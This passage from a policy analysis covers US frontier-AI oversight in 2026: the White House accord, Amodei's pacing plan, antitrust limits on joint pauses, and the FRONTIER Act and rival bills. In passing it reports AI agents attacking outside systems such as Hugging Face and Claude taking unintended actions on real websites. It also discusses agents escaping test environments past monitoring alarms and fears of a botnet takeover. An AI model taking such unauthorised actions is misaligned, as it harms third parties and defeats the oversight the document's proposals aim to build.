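Publishing criteria might help a company design a model that stays just below the threshold, or show an enemy what the government can detect. De Mooy responds by pointing to export controls, for which the government spent decades publishing the encryption strengths and computer speeds that required a licence but kept its assessment methods secret. A similar public screen for AI would be harder to write, because hacking ability has no measure as simple as key length, and later training can change what a model can do. But most developers could use even a rough screen to judge whether to expect a review.

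Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to replace the framework, also wants to move the work out of the security agencies. Nolan quotes her view that it "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Security agencies would still have to supply much of the secret expertise, so a civilian agency might depend on advice it could not publish, though it could publish its decisions and the reasons for them.

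Under a time limit, a short-staffed agency could run out of days before it finishes examining a dangerous model. De Mooy would let officials extend the restriction if they named a legal power and explained why they were using it. So far, the only power they have publicly used is an export law poorly suited to the task. A deadline would therefore be safest alongside a clear statutory power to block a model. Anthropic asked for such a power on the evening it switched off Fable 5, writing that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

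## The White House accord of September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government stop unsafe releases. In September the White House instead announced another voluntary pledge, more than two years after the open letter's signatories had warned against relying on companies' goodwill. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed less severe incidents. The White House was under pressure to respond, but President Trump opposed new safety rules, and a pledge let him respond without adding any. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing.

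### Amodei's three steps

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had published a more ambitious plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do once they were more capable. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast depends heavily on how fast he expects capabilities to grow.

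Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

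No company can gain that much time alone, as the small estimated effect of Anthropic's later training delay suggests. Two of Amodei's three steps therefore involve other companies or governments:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
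2. **Coordination within democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei writes that the steps need not happen in strict order. The third soon met resistance from Trump, who rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

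### What an embedded evaluator does

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models behave as intended. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Because they would work on site, they might notice if the company skipped one of its own tests or ignored a warning from staff. A government institute that receives a model shortly before launch can find out what the model does, but it has little chance of noticing such lapses.

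Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Each company is more willing to hold back if it knows its rivals are doing so, and it would probably not trust their word alone.

His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison works well for access but is weaker for independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor. METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, is a private nonprofit that works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A legal requirement would address that problem but would not by itself answer Karpf's objection about the lack of a penalty.

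Since the essay, METR has published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviews showed that the public version was too reassuring in places, which is the kind of problem Amodei's plan is meant to uncover. But each review covered one section of one report, so they don't establish that evaluators now have the ongoing view of training he promised.

### The four layers

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (by then owned by SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" broadly means AI, not machines that surpass human beings (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump signed an order the same day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

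The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
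2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company has an alarm that should sound when an agent leaves its test environment, and someone has accidentally switched it off. The internal team should discover this by testing the alarm. If the team is careless, or reports to an executive who wants to launch on time, the outside auditor may still find the fault. The auditor reports directly to the board committee, so the executive can't keep the finding from the directors.

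Large companies already check their accounts in much this way, but American law requires listed companies to hire an outside auditor, who applies detailed accounting standards. The accord creates no such requirement, and there is still no agreed method for judging whether a model is safe. An AI auditor could confirm that a company's alarms work but would have more trouble judging whether it has enough of them.

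Including training was a real improvement on the government's June framework, which does not cover what models do inside the companies.

The accord sets no deadline for any of the four layers and no penalty for ignoring them, and it names no authority to enforce them. It also does not give the auditor or the internal team the power to stop a launch. The board committee must make sure that the company fixes problems, but the company could release a model while still fixing them.

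### Compared with the promises of 2023

Four of the accord's six signatories had signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia had joined that September. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had, did not sign the accord.

| Point | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Eight promises, from security to watermarking and research on cancer | Controls on dangerous capabilities, misalignment and unintended hacking |
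| Danger thresholds | None | None |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Information for the public | Reports on what models can do and where they fail | None among the four layers |
| Government enforcer | None | None |
| Link to later law | Promises last until regulations on the same issues take effect | Says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law |

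The accord is narrower and in some ways more precise. An outsider could in principle check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, whereas "protecting children" could mean almost anything. But much depends on what counts as "independent". A company might apply the word to an evaluator that it chose and paid, and that saw only what the company wanted to show.

The accord makes it harder for the public to verify what companies do than the 2023 promises did. Wang and colleagues scored companies on those promises and found an average of 53%, but they could do this only because the companies had published evidence to assess. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, so the public might see the same press release whether or not the company's controls work.

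### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories also gave commercial reasons for supporting the accord. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said companies earn trust through safety, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

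There is a decent case for the accord. It included xAI, whose record on safety frameworks was poor, and six companies could begin without waiting for Congress. If the companies hire auditors and learn what an audit of a frontier model requires, legislators will be able to use that knowledge when they write laws. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the arrangement binding.

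Signing the accord may also matter more in court than Trump's description suggests. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's public assurances. If a company signs the accord and then ignores it, prosecutors have another assurance to compare with its conduct. No court has yet ruled on a claim that a company broke the accord.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This is the most damaging criticism, because a company could have all four layers and still make each too weak to matter. Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that AI has no concept of morality and that corporate boardrooms are hardly known for it. Only the point about boardrooms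 is relevant, because the companies made the promise.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times gave the critics an example when it published its report on the OpenAI employees whose warnings went unheeded. Those employees were doing roughly what the accord asks of its second layer, but the release schedule took priority over their warnings. An independent board committee might have backed them if it had heard the warnings, but OpenAI already had a safety committee. Basu also notes reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start".

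### The first two months

By early December, there was little evidence of compliance, and most of it involved structures that companies had already built or promised. OpenAI's safety committee predates the accord. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and METR's reviews fit the third layer, but Amodei had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators before the signing.

Anthropic gave a clearer sign that it was acting on the first layer. On 9 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The actions were embarrassing enough that it might well have done this without the accord.

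OpenAI did worse in its first known test. Two days after the signing, it dismissed the three safety researchers, one of whom was a contact for METR. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other staff more careful about what they tell METR, and an outside evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk to it.

There is little comparable public evidence about Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia. The accord's reports go to directors, so these companies may have acted without the public knowing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group could ask the companies what they have done, but the accord doesn't oblige them to answer.

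### When slowing down together may be illegal

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. This is the closest the accord comes to Amodei's second step, but it doesn't limit the pace of development. One reason for caution about such a limit is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. If rival carmakers agreed to delay new models, customers would wait longer for better cars and each company would have less pressure to improve. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models looks similar, even if its purpose is safety.

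A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could reply that they want to regulate only a few hazardous steps, but they would be taking a legal risk.

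The problem was known before the accord. In June, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, names the same obstacle and describes four ways to arrange a pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They carry different legal risks:

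- Each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. If it really decides alone, there is no agreement to challenge.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. This is the most exposed version, because the agreement is explicit.
- One auditor tests every developer's models, and all of them pause if any model fails. An auditor makes the arrangement more credible, but the competitors have still agreed to stop together.
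- The law requires developers to run tests and pause if they find danger. They are then obeying a statute and need no agreement with one another.

Mandatory rules would therefore solve a problem that voluntary coordination creates. Companies that want a slower race have a selfish reason to support a law, at least if it also binds their rivals.

The risk became concrete on 18 September, eleven days before the signing, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim looks weak if it rests only on the public statements. Executives can hold similar opinions without having agreed to anything, and American law generally protects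 competitors who jointly ask the government for action, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did in July. But even a weak suit is expensive, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety staff from talking to their counterparts at other companies.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. OpenAI needs no waiver to hire an auditor or fix its monitoring, and publishing a safety method for everyone to use is unlikely to harm competition. The waiver matters more for the step Amodei considers necessary, an agreement among companies on how fast to go.

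In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption written for safety could also protect companies that wanted to coordinate on prices or keep out newcomers. Guidance could clarify which meetings and standards the government considers acceptable, but it would not stop private customers from suing. It would therefore help more with sharing safety research than with a joint slowdown.

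## Proposals in Congress and the companies' call for binding rules

A law could set the pace for the whole industry without raising the antitrust problem. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, though Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

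Most bills contain only some of what binding federal oversight would need. A law has to give companies a duty, make someone responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable, let someone outside the company check compliance, and let an official or a court order corrections and punish refusals. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's alarms miss half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment. If the law requires only the audit, the company can carry on testing, because no official can suspend the tests until the alarms are fixed.

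### The bargain over state law

Each proposal also has to address what happens to the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules in their place, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump tried another route that December, signing an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and asked his advisers to draft a bill under which federal law would displace state law, which is known as preemption. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 took effect on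 schedule a few weeks later.

These failures made a bargain possible. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that people who want preemption cannot get it without votes from people who want safety rules, and that industry can block safety rules that come without preemption. The bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is an attempt to trade preemption for safety rules.

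### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Much of its 269 pages concerned jobs, research and education. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the part on frontier models would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework.

Each of these developers would also have had to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. SB 53 does not require an outsider to check either. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that audits would have taken place twice a year, with more at the CAISI director's request, and that an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the attorney general.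 The attorney general could then have asked a court for an injunction.

In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have displaced the three frontier safety laws, along with a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, neither of which is about catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling.

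The main federal duties would also have expired after three years. Congress would have had to revisit the subject, but people would have had little reason to build an auditing profession. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, but the federal government could have taken over any such case by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An administration friendly to a company could therefore have replaced a tough lawsuit with a lenient one.

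### The FRONTIER Act

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill limited to frontier models. The bill sorts developers into tiers, according to the later *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years, must also publish a framework and be audited every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which can see the developer's records at any time.

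| Question | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits? | A body licensed by CAISI, twice a year | An independent auditor every year, plus a licensed body with continuing access at the largest developers |
| Who picks the licensed body? | The company | The company |
| Who sets the safety standard? | The company, with the auditor judging whether it is adequate | The company, above minimum requirements set by a new Commerce official |
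| What must companies report? | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Critical incidents, and for large developers also catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Who can order a correction? | A court, if an attorney general asks | The secretary of commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| What happens to state law? | A three-year freeze on laws about developing AI models | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk |
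| Are whistleblowers protected? | Yes | No |

The most important addition is an emergency power under which the secretary of commerce may suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 unless the secretary makes a new finding. The secretary must give reasons and state what the company must do to have the order lifted, and the company can demand a hearing and go to court. These are most of the safeguards that Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department forced its models off the market in June. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could presumably still use export law by giving a different reason.

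Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate defiance would be a crime. Suppose again that launching a month early is worth $100 million to a company. At the maximum penalty, a single violation lasting 30 days would cost $300 million, so the company would lose money even if no one were prosecuted. Other violations could cost up to $1 million a day each, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty for an entire violation at $1 million.

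The bill has weaknesses. The licensed body depends on its client for its fee, much as credit-rating agencies depended on the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated too generously before the 2008 financial crisis. The sponsors seem aware of this, since the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether these bodies are independent of the industry. The licensed body must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an optimist and a pessimist could reach opposite conclusions from the same records. The emergency power doesn't apply if the body finds that a company's precautions are inadequate but that disaster is not imminent.

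The thresholds also leave gaps. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit, because it would not meet the $50 million revenue threshold. The new Commerce official may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so dangerous models could fall below them if developers learn to train such models with less computing power.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, considers the removal of the whistleblower section odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but does not protect employees who use it. Under the June draft, a worker fired for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law could have been reinstated with double back pay.

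The narrower preemption clause won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised it along with the auditing rules, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors' summary still lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would displace. But states would keep their generally applicable laws, including those under which California is suing OpenAI, so California would lose less than this list suggests.

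The bill might also have covered the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not, because its summary counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had backed the June draft, asked for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September. Trahan proposed revisions to the bill on 19 November. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so the revisions probably matter most as a starting point for the next attempt.

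### Rival plans in the House and Senate

Also on 19 November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad plan with support from both parties. Members can't vote on an outline, but a second bipartisan group makes it less likely that work on AI safety legislation in the House depends on Obernolte and Trahan alone.

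Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles in October that would give government a larger role than the FRONTIER Act does. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, would set the safety standards. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm that companies complied. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that national security experts could test whether models help with biological and nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. Companies would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

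Cantwell's plan is stricter than the FRONTIER Act about who sets the standard, but vaguer about what happens to a company that ignores it, because she left enforcement for later negotiation. The plan is still a large change from earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill to have CAISI develop voluntary testing standards.

Other members would put different departments in charge. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers including "scheming behavior" and loss of control (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. The department would have to consult the commerce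 secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Which of three departments a company had to obey would matter in an emergency that lasts hours.

The proposals did not move quickly. On 16 September, members of both parties sent a letter urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on his own AI bill without Cantwell.

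### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

The companies also called for stricter rules as 2026 went on. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, explains that Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules, he argued, might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought this reason no longer applied once Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do to computer security.

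Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. A qualified outsider would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorised and inspected. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and protect it against political favouritism.

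The blocking power Amodei proposes is close to licensing and goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company release a model unless an official finds an imminent catastrophe. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing when applied to the tests themselves. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a required figure, but there is no agreed test of whether a model would turn against its developer. An agency with this power would have to make some of its decisions on disputed evidence.

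In November he outlined five principles for legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier of AI.

The first three proposals build on what Anthropic already does or had already asked for. The last two are new as proposals for American law, and would limit how fast Anthropic could do research as well as what it could sell. Amodei calls the list "an early outline" and still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

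OpenAI reached a similar position later. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), released in June, proposed a national framework based on the state safety laws and a stronger CAISI. On 9 September Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He also said governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. His list did not include a power for officials to block a particular model, the central part of Amodei's June proposal.

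Six days later Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Are the companies still avoiding oversight?

The 2024 letter's signatories said that AI companies had strong incentives to avoid oversight. Two of the leading companies now publicly ask for that oversight, and one of them wants the government to be able to stop its products. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that companies resist any rule that might cost them money.

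The companies' call for binding rules is weaker evidence that they support regulation than it looks, because defeating a bill no longer meant avoiding oversight. In 2024, a company that defeated a bill was left alone. By the autumn of 2026, companies faced several state laws, a lawsuit from California's attorney general, and a federal review with secret criteria that could take a product off the market in an evening. A clear statute might be less burdensome. It would also bind competitors, which would remove the main disadvantage of being careful alone.

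The rules that companies resist give a better idea of the limits of their support for regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and tried to soften SB 53, both of which would have bound it sooner than any federal bill. In September it endorsed only parts of the FRONTIER Act. It still wanted Congress, not the states, to require independent technical assessments, though it supported state audit rules until Congress acted. Meanwhile, its president was funding a campaign against state rules. Anthropic has been more consistent, since it endorsed SB 53 early and has funded a group that supports regulation, but it weakened its own promise to pause in the same year it asked for a law.

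So companies still have an incentive to resist regulation, but it leads them to oppose particular rules at particular times more than regulation as such. Almost any behaviour can be made to fit that claim. A fairer test is how a company responds to a bill that is close to passing and could delay a launch it cares about. California's SB 1047 was such a bill, and OpenAI opposed it in 2024. Congress has not yet had a comparable bill.

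### The capture objection

Some opponents of regulation agree that the companies act from self-interest, but draw the opposite conclusion. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Sacks's prediction that a regulator would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval, like drivers at a department of motor vehicles, while China ignored the same constraints.

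Eric Miller, a technology adviser, makes the economic argument at greater length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that a large company can pay for tests and compliance staff, but a ten-person start-up can't. He compares Amodei to the maker of a patented drug who is allowed to design the approval process for generic versions of it.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, mostly by exempting developers below a certain size. The text of the FRONTIER Act supports his claim. Miller's start-up would have no duties unless it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would not need an audit unless it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If an audit cost $5 million a year, the smallest developer that needed one would pay $15 million over three years, or 1.5% of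 its AI spending. Thomas argues more generally that building a frontier model already costs billions, so compliance costs keep few people out.

The objection has more force for open-weight models. Because nobody can recall published weights, a regulator would have good reason to demand more evidence before an open model is released. That would favour companies like Anthropic that sell only closed models. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open weights, and Lehane warns against making frontier safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name". Neither says how a power to reverse a release would apply to open-weight models.

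Sacks's worry about queues applies to Amodei's proposal but hardly to the FRONTIER Act, which requires no approval before release. Kahn points out that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than American ones. He also repeats Stuart Russell's joke that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has more regulations to follow than OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

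Thomas would address regulatory capture by making the companies' influence open. American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes binding rules, inspects its members and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. Thomas would turn the Frontier Model Forum into a similar body, with both independent directors and company representatives on its board and a new federal agency overseeing it. Rules could then change in months as models improved, and members could agree on safety measures without breaking antitrust law. But FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI version might have a dozen, which Thomas admits would concentrate power. The agency would need resolve to overrule a board on which every major AI company had a seat.

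### The coalition's demands and the route through the courts

ARI and the other organisations that wrote to the Senate in September want nearly the reverse of Thomas's plan. They asked that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They also called for compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum, with states free to add stricter rules.

The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits. It partly meets the demand for standards, because companies would write their own frameworks above a federal minimum, whose strictness would be up to officials. It does not meet the demand for a federal floor that states can build on, since states could not add new duties in the areas it covers. Some signatories seem willing to accept the compromise. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" in an analysis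 that Rep. Lori Trahan's office republished.

Another signatory, Public Citizen, went to court without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI could pose to humanity.

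A judge could in principle order a company to stop, which no federal safety statute yet allows. But under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they have lost money or property, and most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened. A judge may also be reluctant to decide the future of an industry while legislators are debating it. The suit also gives executives who see their warnings quoted in the complaint a reason to stop giving them.

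Lawsuits over harm that has already occurred have a stronger legal basis. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Such a law would make companies pay for ordinary accidents, but it would do less about a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

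### A Democratic Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Cantwell is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz, a Texas Republican, wants "independent judges" to assess AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the "patchwork" of state laws. Cantwell's principles would then become a starting point for legislation, and the House could bring a revised FRONTIER Act to the floor without Republican leaders' consent.

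Passing a law will still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who opposed new safety rules in September, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats could drop preemption to satisfy the coalition, but they would then lose the main thing Republicans such as Cruz want from a deal. The most likely law is therefore still some version of the trade that Obernolte and Trahan proposed, perhaps with a federal minimum strict enough to make up for what the states would lose.

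The new majority's committee chairs can subpoena documents and witnesses without the president's approval. They could demand the unpublished framework the administration uses to review models, and ask the accord's signatories which auditors they have hired.
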